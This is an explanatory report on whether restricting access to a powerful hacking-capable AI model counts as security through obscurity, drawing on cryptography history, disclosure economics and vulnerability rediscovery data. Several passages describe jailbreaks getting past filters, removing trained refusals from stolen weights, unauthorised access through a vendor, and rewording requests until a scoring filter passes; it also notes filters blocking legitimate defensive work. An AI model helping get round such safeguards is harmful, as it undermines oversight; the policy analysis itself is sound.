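# Restricting access to AI models: secrecy as a safeguard when others can build the same capability

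## What is held back when access to an AI model is restricted?

Restricting access to an AI model means offering it only to users its developer or a government has approved. Developers do this when they think a model could help people do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer systems. Critics reply that a company can restrict its own model but cannot stop others from building a similar one. Some, such as the open-source software company Red Hat, cite the old rule against security through obscurity, the practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or that a weakness exists. Whether the rule applies depends first on what the developer withholds.

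### Weights, compute and safeguards

The behaviour of a model such as Claude or ChatGPT depends on its weights, a huge collection of numbers. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) borrows the image of a machine full of interconnected knobs that turns an input into an output. During training, software gives the machine an input, compares the result with the output the developer wanted, and adjusts the knobs slightly to bring the next attempt closer. The weights are the positions of the knobs when the developer stops, after an enormous number of rounds. They can be stored in a computer file, which a thief can copy like any other file.

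Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which for training is usually counted in arithmetic operations. Someone who obtains the finished weights doesn't have to train the model but still needs machines to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, cost at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers. Renting processors is often easier, and the smallest models they looked at ran on a personal computer.

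The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can only send requests to the developer's service and get answers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as the filters Anthropic added when it opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, which flag requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. Flagged requests are refused or sent to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to look for abuse.

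None of these safeguards is fully reliable. People find jailbreaks, ways of asking that get past them, and Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected no provider could yet prevent all jailbreaks. It aimed to make them narrow or expensive and to catch the successful ones by monitoring. That plan works only while the model runs on machines that the developer controls. A copy of the weights keeps the model's trained refusals, but a capable person who has the copy can remove them with further training.

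### From internal use to free download

Brammer sets out seven levels of access, from most closed to most open. At the first, only the developer's staff can use the model. At the second, the developer publishes a paper about it. The third and fourth are hosted services, one of which gives researchers a deeper look inside the model. The fifth allows downloads for approved applicants, the sixth allows downloads for anyone, and the seventh releases every component. Her scale has no separate level for a hosted model reserved for vetted users, which is the arrangement now in dispute.

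A developer that uses a model only internally keeps every form of control over it and can log each request, retrain the model or delete it. Internal use still carries some risk. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, the long technical document that accompanied the announcement, that it also has a variant with no safeguards for internal testing. Publishing a paper gives away no weights, but it cannot be undone, and it can show rivals that something is possible. Brammer thinks the readers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the findings but not quite skilled enough to have made them.

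Vetted access lets outsiders in while the weights stay put. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) shows how this worked by December 2026. Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID, organisations with registration details, and applicants describe the security work they do. The program has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
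- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and the writing of attack tools. Only organisations qualify, with up to 75 users each.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests on things like power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic loosens the filters to suit the access tier, stores most participants' data to watch for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. It cannot fully control how carefully everyone involved guards their logins. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

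Anyone with an account can use a public service with safeguards, but the developer can still read any logs it keeps, limit each user's requests, tighten filters quickly, ban users or shut the service down. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic objected but concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. A developer could not disable copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Even with a hosted model, it could not recall answers that users had already received.

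A developer loses most of its control over a model when it lets people download the weights. If it requires them to apply first, it knows who took a copy, at least until someone passes one on. Brammer recounts that the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online a week after the company began taking requests from researchers. If anyone can download the weights, the developer may not even know who has them. It can still publish a better version or take down its own copy, but it cannot see what people do with the copies they have. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally run models as hard or impossible to monitor.

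Defenders sometimes want a model that its developer can't control. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion into its systems. Restrictions on Anthropic's model blocked the work, so the team downloaded GLM 5.2, from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. GLM 5.2 analysed the logs without refusing, and the stolen passwords in them stayed on the company's computers. An attacker could also have downloaded and run the model.

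### Vulnerability, exploit and patch

Most of the evidence about restricted models concerns hacking, so this report uses three security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security, an exploit is a working method of using that flaw, and a patch is a change that fixes it.

A bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to break into, is a simple example. Computers on the internet send data in numbered pieces, and the receiver reports which ranges of numbers have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. Together with a second bug later in the code, this created a vulnerability that existed for 27 years. The exploit was a report with an absurd starting number, which crashed the machine that received it. OpenBSD published a patch on 25 March 2026. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds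 necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) shows that the patch added one check, which makes the system ignore reports that start too early.

Mythos Preview had found the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs and also produced several dozen other findings.

A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. It also helps attackers find the bug, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, and a model that writes exploits quickly makes that gap more dangerous.

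Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and that an attacker needs both. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into an attack. The model's big improvement was in exploitation. When Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named the ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the cautious rollout.

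### The April 2026 decision

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make it generally available. For defensive work, it gave access to eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It wanted defenders to start fixing vulnerabilities before that happened. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. In June the company added about 150 organisations, and in October it moved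 the members into the top tier of the verification program.

Anthropic disclosed that the capability existed. It published test scores and an outline of its method, which was to run the model on a program with an instruction amounting to "please find a security vulnerability". It withheld the model's weights and denied almost everyone use of the model. It also kept secret the flaws that nobody had yet fixed, which in April were over 99% of those it had found. For some of these flaws it published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. The hashes will later let outsiders confirm that the document existed in April.

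Secrecy about Claude Mythos Preview makes claims about its abilities harder to check. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but thought the caution was warranted. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* offers some outside confirmation. The British government testers reported an improvement over earlier frontier models, the most capable of their time, with the clearest gain in simulated attacks that take many steps.

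### Four claims in one dispute

The objection that restriction fails because others can build the same capability combines several claims. These need separate answers, because someone can accept that the capability will spread and still want to delay it.

Anthropic's reason for acting presupposes that others can build the capability. This is more plausible because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the company did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a rival that wants only a better programming assistant may end up with a hacking tool. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called it "naive to assume others aren't able to easily replicate similar results". He also said that anybody with a computer could develop powerful offensive capabilities in a short time. That is a much stronger claim, because a criminal with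 a laptop may be unable to build what a rival laboratory with its own data centres can.

If others will soon build the same capability, the case for restricting access depends on how soon, and Anthropic said only that it would "not be long." A few weeks would barely give a software company time to test its fixes, while in several years much of the old code might be replaced. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability that August.

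**Delaying wider access is useful.** Schneier on Security calls it sensible to give the largest software vendors early access, because they can patch first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much people can clean up with months of private access, and what will never get fixed. If most of the important systems stay unpatched, the delay slows attackers somewhat but does little to help defenders.

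**The delay is worthwhile despite its drawbacks.** Giving big vendors early access does not directly protect industrial control systems or the firmware in medical devices. Filters also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered. Someone also has to decide who gets access, and in April 2026 one company did so while consulting the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Those still waiting had to search their own systems for flaws with weaker tools.

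## Is a restricted model a case of security through obscurity?

The rule against security through obscurity is older than computers. People developed it while working out how to make door locks, army ciphers and, later, shared computers that keep intruders out. A model like Claude Mythos Preview raises a different worry, because it helps people break into things that others have built. A rule about how to build secure systems may not settle who should have access to such a model.

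### Locks, ciphers and shared computers

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked locks by Bramah and Chubb, two leading English makers. The Bramah lock had stood in the firm's window unchallenged for so long that Hobbs's offer to pick it came as a surprise, according to an account in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*. People then argued about whether anyone should discuss such weaknesses in print.

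Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), thought that weaknesses in locks should be discussed openly. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it, so silence would keep the information only from honest owners. They compared this to exposing how London milk was watered down, which mainly helped customers because milkmen already knew the tricks. They also expected publicity to push makers to improve their locks, and the Bramah firm did refit its challenge lock with newer improvements before offering the challenge again.

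Price also prints the opposite complaint, that Hobbs's method had been in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for nearly twenty years but very few people knew that, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes", and that Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England who had the right tools and fingers. The need for the right tools and skill was a real obstacle. A later edition of Hobbs and Dodd includes Bramah's reply that Hobbs had needed sixteen days, and that another man had failed to open one of the firm's locks after keeping it for a year and working on it in the evenings.

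The case for publishing therefore assumes that criminals already know what would be published. That was at least plausible for lock-picking, but it is much less plausible for a capability that a single laboratory has just developed. It becomes more plausible as others develop it too.

Thirty years later, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs turned the argument into a design rule for French army ciphers. The second of his six requirements, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. "Secrecy" here refers to the tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. So many people would have to carry this material that any battle might expose it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

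Kerckhoffs also had reason to think that the secret methods of his day were weak. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key, and the son managed it in a few hours.

Some officers argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher need not stay secure any longer. Kerckhoffs disagreed. The commander of a besieged town may send the relieving army information that stays sensitive for days, and an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. His rule was for a system that a whole army would use indefinitely, and he accepted that many ingenious methods would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time.

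In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since designers must expect the enemy to find out eventually. His argument also shows how little security a secret design can add. An enemy who doesn't know which of three ciphers produced a message can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. If the three are equally likely and have equally many keys, the enemy has three times as many possibilities to check. Making the key two bits (binary digits) longer would multiply the possibilities by four.

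Saltzer and Schroeder brought the rule into computing under the name "open design" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Protection should depend on keeping particular keys or passwords from attackers, not on keeping the mechanism secret. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening the protection, and sceptical users can check it too. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and acknowledged that some people used to military security would still hide the design, because that makes an attack harder and raises the attacker's risk of getting caught.

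### Why the key can be secret

Any such system has to keep something secret. Petitcolas (2023) generalises the old advice in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A user can change a leaked password, which makes the old one useless, but replacing a cipher machine whose design has leaked means designing another and getting it to everybody who needs it.

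A key must also be hard to guess. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough if an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to defeat a protection its work factor, and suggest comparing it with the likely attacker's resources.

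Many possible keys are not enough to make a cipher secure. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, but Shannon calculated that some 30 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one solution. Codebreakers find it by counting letters instead of trying every key. Kerckhoffs noted that about one letter in five in French is an E. A good modern cipher has no known useful shortcut of this sort.

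### Methods, weights and capability

A developer that restricts a model may be keeping its methods secret, guarding a particular file, or benefiting from how few others can build the same capability. People who call this security through obscurity tend not to distinguish between the three.

Developers often don't publish how they trained a model or exactly what their filters look for. If safety depends on attackers not knowing these details, this is security through obscurity in the classic sense. For example, a filter that blocks requests for exploits only when they contain certain words works until someone finds out which words. The way to test a filter is to assume that attackers have read its full design and see how many it still stops. Real filters would probably still stop some of them.

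A company can keep exclusive possession of a model's weights even when everyone knows that the file exists and which company has it. In this respect, guarding weights resembles guarding a key. But a company can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them, as it could with a stolen key. The weights are themselves the valuable thing being protected, and the thief's copy will work as well as before even if the company trains a new model.

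The keys in a restricted-access program are the logins of approved users, which the developer can cancel. This is ordinary access control, which the critics' own tradition recommends. Saltzer and Schroeder include "least privilege", the principle that each user should have only the access the job requires, in the same list as open design. They give the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. A company can publish how its safeguards work and still decide who may use the model.

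When a safeguard relies on the scarcity of a capability, the attacker lacks the means to attack more than information. A burglar needs the key to a particular safe, or some way round it, but an attacker who wants an AI model to find vulnerabilities doesn't need Anthropic's weights if another equally capable model will do.

Shannon's theory excluded what he called privacy systems, such as telephones that scramble speech, where the listener needs special equipment to recover the message. He regarded these systems as a technological problem, and his theory assumed that the enemy had any equipment needed to intercept and record the signal. Restricting a model, like scrambling speech, gives protection that lasts until the other side gets the equipment.

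### A 128-bit key and a training run

The number of possible keys shows how different a key is from a capability. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with no shortcut has to try half of them on average.

Suppose the attacker has 100,000 processors, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that testing a key takes only one operation, which is a very generous assumption. Trying every key would take about 270 billion years, roughly twenty times the age of the universe. The same machines could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and several organisations can afford a run of that size.

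If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the key search would still take 270 million years on the same budget, while a month-long training run would cost only what 100 processors cost before. The key's owner could also cancel the attacker's gain by adding ten bits to the key, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 1,024 at almost no expense. A developer has no comparable way to make its rivals' training runs more expensive, and those runs get cheaper as methods improve.

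The comparison somewhat understates how hard the model is to reproduce, because the 10^26 operations cover only one successful run. A newcomer would also need data, skilled engineers and probably some failed attempts. But many attackers won't have to train anything, because they can wait for somebody else to do it and publish the weights. The cost of training therefore keeps the capability only from those who can't pay it and can't get a copy from someone else, whereas finding the key is infeasible for everyone.

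### What the history of obscurity suggests for AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) give the fullest comparison of the old debate and the new one in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They grant that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they object to making obscurity the main protection instead of one measure among many, because this gives a false sense of security and tends to weaken the system over time. They also say that the case for transparency does not require disclosing every detail.

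Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI. Developers should state which threats a system does not protect against, as well as those it does. Developers should also invite outsiders to look for flaws and have a proper procedure for handling their reports. And because most people cannot judge these systems for themselves, society needs institutions that check on their behalf. Hall and colleagues complain that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research that would find flaws.

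A developer could follow most of this advice without releasing any weights. It could describe its safeguards, let independent researchers attack them and publish the results. Restricted access makes this harder if the developer also chooses the researchers, and critics of the secrecy around Mythos Preview have a fair point about this.

Hall and colleagues write about the transparency of AI systems, not how to secure them. In the full version of the paper, they see only "limited parallels" between the misuse of AI and earlier arguments over encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Although criminals use both, security researchers overwhelmingly supported developing them because the same functions protect dissidents and journalists, and because studying such tools is the way to understand the harms. Hall and colleagues say that this judgement depends on context.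 A model that writes exploits is a different case, because an exploit gets someone into another person's computer, while an encrypted message protects its sender. Defenders do have uses for exploits, but the benefit is less direct.

One of their own examples supports both openness and restriction. Companies and governments used to publish datasets after removing names, believing that this made people anonymous. Researchers then showed how to identify individuals in the data, including in viewing histories from Netflix. Publishing these attacks improved practice, as advocates of openness would expect. But organisations also became less willing to publish sensitive datasets, since nobody could take back the ones already online. Publishing a weakness in the data was a separate decision from releasing the data, and the same distinction applies to AI models.

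Hall and colleagues mention another difficulty that, as far as they know, has no good analogue in security. AI developers often optimise a system against a measure, and publishing the measure can make it easier to game. A filter that scores how dangerous requests are is a plausible example, because an attacker who knows the scoring can keep rewording a request until it passes. Keeping the scoring private may help, though the attacker can learn some of it by trial and error.

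In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) try to prove that obscurity backfires. They model a contest between honest hackers, who report the flaws they find, and malicious ones, who exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses a system to examine, and only closed systems cost anything to examine. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to pay that cost. For example, if a flaw is worth 2 to an honest hacker and 10 to a malicious one, and getting started on a closed system costs 3, only the malicious hacker will examine it.

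Crowding complicates this, because each extra hacker on a system lowers everyone else's chance of finding a flaw first. Park and Park still prove that, with enough hackers, honest hackers are more likely to find flaws first in an open system than in a closed one, and malicious hackers are less likely to. The proof requires at least a few honest hackers who can examine an open system without effort, and it doesn't necessarily hold if everyone has to make a small effort.

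Park and Park remark that AI companies have used similar reasoning to justify keeping models secret. Their result is a good argument against making it hard to test a model's safeguards, since criminals will test them regardless. It applies less to withholding a model that finds flaws in other people's software. In their game, a closed system takes honest and malicious hackers the same effort to examine. Vetted access to a bug-finding model reduces that effort only for approved defenders, which should help them find flaws before attackers do.

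### Obscurity as one layer

Pavlovic (2011) takes a more sympathetic view of obscurity in *Gaming security by obscurity*. He points out that cryptographers have already relaxed one unrealistic assumption about attackers. Shannon wanted security even against someone with unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman assumed limited power instead, which let designers rely on problems that merely take too long to solve. But cryptographers still assume that an attacker will find any method of attack that exists. Pavlovic asks why they should credit attackers with unlimited ingenuity when real ones have limited skill at reasoning and programming.

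Pavlovic suggests that designers could exploit this limit with programs that are easy to write but hard for anyone else to work out. This is a research proposal, and he says that people who practise obscurity today do it without any discernible method.

His other suggestion is to learn about the attackers. An intruder needs only one way in, so the defender must guard every entrance. Once inside, the intruder has to hide every sign of their presence, because the defender needs to find only one. People who misuse a hosted model are in a similar position to an intruder already inside, since they have to send their requests to the developer's machines. If they don't know which patterns the developer watches for, they don't know what to hide. Keeping those patterns secret therefore seems reasonable in addition to identity checks and account bans. Detection rules are also fairly easy to change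 after a leak, an advantage they share with keys.

Obscurity protects ordinary software less well. Pavlovic's argument depends on attackers having limited ability to discover attacks, and a model like Mythos Preview increases that ability. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD code that anybody could read, but too few people with the right skills had looked closely enough. Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. A model that can search thousands of programs cheaply makes up for the shortage of skilled reviewers, for attackers as well as defenders.

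### How far the label fits

"Security through obscurity" is mostly the wrong description of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The company was open about what the model could do. Even if the enemy knew everything about Mythos Preview except the weights and the logins, as Shannon would assume, they would still have to steal a copy, get an approved account, or find or build an equally good model. The restriction would work until then.

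The label "security through obscurity" fits better where Anthropic relies on unpublished details of its filters. It also fits software with an unpatched vulnerability, which is safe only while attackers don't know about the flaw. This was true before anyone trained a model to find such flaws. Restricting the model lets the software rely on attackers' ignorance a little longer. Critics are right that this is a poor basis for security, but the remedy is to fix the software, which releasing the model to everyone at once would not do. Vulnerability disclosure rules address the older, separate question of how long a finder should keep a flaw secret.

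Mislabeling a restricted model as security through obscurity matters in practice because it directs attention to leaks, which end protection that depends on a secret. A restricted model's protection depends on scarcity, so it can end without a leak when another laboratory trains a comparable model and posts the weights online. This would still happen if Anthropic guarded its own copy perfectly. The timing depends on how much the training costs, who can pay for it and whether they decide to publish the result.

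## When does secrecy protect, and when does it only delay?

Someone who discovers a software flaw can keep it secret, but others may still find it without a leak, just as they may build a model with the same capability as a restricted one. Security researchers have argued for decades about how long software flaws stay secret and whether keeping them secret does any good.

### Who gains more from disclosure

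People who design ciphers distrust secrecy, while soldiers are taught to keep secrets. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to explain how they could both be right. He starts from the fact that disclosure helps both attackers and defenders to some degree. Secrecy makes sense when attackers would gain more from disclosure than defenders would.

Advocates of open source software assume that disclosure helps attackers little, because they could study the program anyway, and helps defenders a lot, because outsiders can review it. Military planners assume the opposite. A submarine crew gains a great deal from learning when an enemy convoy sails, while few outsiders who read the timetable will suggest a safer route. Sometimes neither side gains much, because the information is already widely known. The difficult cases are those where disclosure helps both sides a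 lot, such as when someone publishes a warning about a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

Swire uses a hidden pit to show what determines the attackers' gain. Suppose a defender digs a pit and covers it with leaves. This is an excellent defence against a single attack by strangers, but once the first attacker falls in, any companions walk round the hole, and so does everyone they talk to. The defender can dig another pit elsewhere, but that takes time. So the value of hiding the pit depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, how freely they share it, and how easily the defender can change the arrangement.

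Software that millions of people use is at the other extreme. An attacker can buy a copy and try thousands of inputs on it, unobserved and with no penalty for failure. Whatever works on that copy will probably work on everyone else's, and the attacker can post it online. If each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing the weakness, the secret has a 99% chance of surviving one attempt but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. The company that makes the software can change the defence by issuing a patch, but the owners then have to install it. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), had already singled out packaged software, firewalls and encryption as areas where obscurity is weak.

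Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model ranks its factors as high or low without attaching numbers. Attackers' learning is particularly hard to estimate. When Swire announced the paper on a mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity raised a related objection, asking "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and then whether Swire would know if somebody had stolen his chair (Aitel, 2004). Unlike the owner of a pit, who can see that someone has fallen in, the owner of a secret file may not notice that someone has copied it, and may keep relying on its secrecy after that secrecy is lost.

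Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* says Swire's discussion is worthwhile but slightly misses the point of Kerckhoffs's principle. That seems right about the principle, since a designer who can put all the secrecy into a replaceable key doesn't need to consider who gains from knowing the rest of the system. Swire's question of who gains matters when no such key is available, as with a restricted model.

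A filter on a public AI service resembles mass-market software, because attackers can try many wordings and share the ones that work. Unlike software vendors, the developer can see the attempts and change the filter for everyone at once. The capability behind the filter is harder to fit into Swire's model, in which attackers learn by attacking, because a rival laboratory can develop a similar capability without using Anthropic's service.

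### Publish, keep quiet or set a deadline

People who found flaws in another company's software used to tell the vendor and then wait, sometimes for a very long time. In the 1990s, some grew impatient and set up public mailing lists, where they published flaws immediately, occasionally with instructions for exploiting them. This practice, called full disclosure, lets users take precautions and puts pressure on vendors, but opponents say it also tells criminals about flaws that nobody can yet patch.

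Coordinated disclosure, formerly known as responsible disclosure, is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately and the public learns of it when a patch is ready. A deadline keeps the vendor from stalling. CERT/CC, which often mediates between finders and vendors, allowed 45 days and gave extensions for difficult fixes, according to Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005).

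Ozment also reviews economic research on these policies. Arora and colleagues found that immediate publication made vendors more likely to patch, and to patch faster, but also increased attacks. In a separate theoretical model, they concluded that the best deadline gives vendors some time, but less than they would like. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that no single deadline suits every flaw, because the right one depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software.

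All these policies assume that someone ought to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, doubted that this does much good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), imagines a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw. If the researcher tells the vendor, the vendor publishes a patch, and criminals learn of the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. Call the cost of the resulting attacks C_pub. If the researcher says nothing, there may be no attacks at all. But with some probability p a criminal finds the same flaw and exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

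p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If attacks after publication would cost $10 million and secret exploitation would add $2 million, disclosure is worthwhile only when p is above 83%. If secret exploitation would add $30 million instead, the threshold falls to 25%.

Rescorla then tried to estimate p from a public database of vulnerabilities. If finding flaws used up the supply, people should find fewer and fewer in each version of a program. He saw only very weak signs of this. Even with assumptions that favoured disclosure, half of a program's flaws remained undiscovered after about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that the supply hardly shrinks. In that case, two people would rarely find the same flaw, and most patches would alert criminals to flaws they would never have found.

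Rescorla also argued that delay has value even if someone eventually finds every flaw, because people generally prefer damage later to the same damage now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eventual damage from a criminal's discovery counts for about 89% as much as it would today, and at 12% it counts for 66%. Disclosure now would be justified only if a criminal's discovery did 12% more damage than a researcher's at the lower rate, or about 52% more at the higher one. He thought this unlikely, because people tend to notice widespread secret attacks and the flaw soon becomes public.

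The conclusion has limits that matter for AI. Rescorla was mainly discussing the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research into new kinds of flaw, and into finding flaws automatically, might well be worthwhile. He also accepted that the calculation changes if criminals are already exploiting a flaw, and that faster patching strengthens the case for disclosure by lowering C_pub.

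Some replies came on a cryptography mailing list, where Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his long experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that how often this happens was an open question that hadn't been studied enough. Arnold Reinhold objected that Rescorla had treated attackers as one group. He argued that terrorists, organised criminals and hostile governments were probably stockpiling flaws for later use, whereas hackers out to impress each other were more like unpaid testers. In Rescorla's formula, an attacker who can keep quiet and choose valuable targets makes C_priv much larger.

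Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws that more than one person had found, and checked with the people credited that they had not worked together. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only people who reported a flaw to Microsoft before the patch came out, which usually took less than three months.

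Ozment's result disproves the claim that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. It does not by itself show that disclosure is worthwhile, since 7.7% is far below either threshold in the example above. But others have much longer to find a flaw that is left unpatched for ten years, so whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how quickly the probability of rediscovery rises.

### How long a secret stays exclusive

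Rediscovery means that someone independently finds a flaw or result that another party is keeping secret. If this happens with probability p each year, the secret remains exclusive after t years with probability (1 − p)^t. Two 2017 studies estimated p, before AI models could do much of the searching.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analyzed data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, provided by a private group that finds software flaws and builds exploits for them. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and made public 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock.

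Another estimate in the same study implies a much higher rate, about 13% a year. For the 127 exploits with complete enough records, Ablon and Bogart estimated that half of the flaws would become public within 5.07 years. At 5.76% a year, only about a quarter would. The two calculations cover different sets of exploits, which probably explains much of the gap. The 5.76% figure includes flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code and flaws whose status was uncertain, while the 5.07-year estimate leaves them out.

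*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports of 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. The October revision puts the share of vulnerabilities rediscovered within a year at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The often-quoted figure of 15% to 20% comes from the first version, published in July 2017, which mistakenly counted some repeated reports from Google's own automatic testing system or from the same person as rediscoveries.

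| Estimate | Yearly rate | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until half are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly figure | 5.76% | 94% | 89% | 74% | 11.7 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 5.1 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 78% | 61% | 29% | 2.8 years |

The 12.7% rate gives a half-life of 5.1 years, almost exactly the median in the RAND study, so the studies may disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The match is partly luck, because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when somebody made it public, so their figures would exclude a rival government that found it and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted reports to vendors, and mostly had to stop counting once a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw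 that has already been fixed.

The formula also assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year. In the Chrome data, 6.9% of the flaws had a second finder within a month. At that pace the figure would have reached 58% within a year, but it was only about 10%. Some flaws are easier to find, and those tend to be found first. Patches also cut the count short, so the real slowdown was probably smaller. A long period without reports is little evidence that a flaw will stay hidden. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, existed for more than two years before anyone reported it, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

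Low rates still produce many rediscoveries when someone holds many secrets. If 10,000 of the serious flaws that Anthropic's partners have found stayed unpatched for a year, outsiders would find roughly 600 to 1,300 of them at the overall rates in the table, and the holder would not know which ones.

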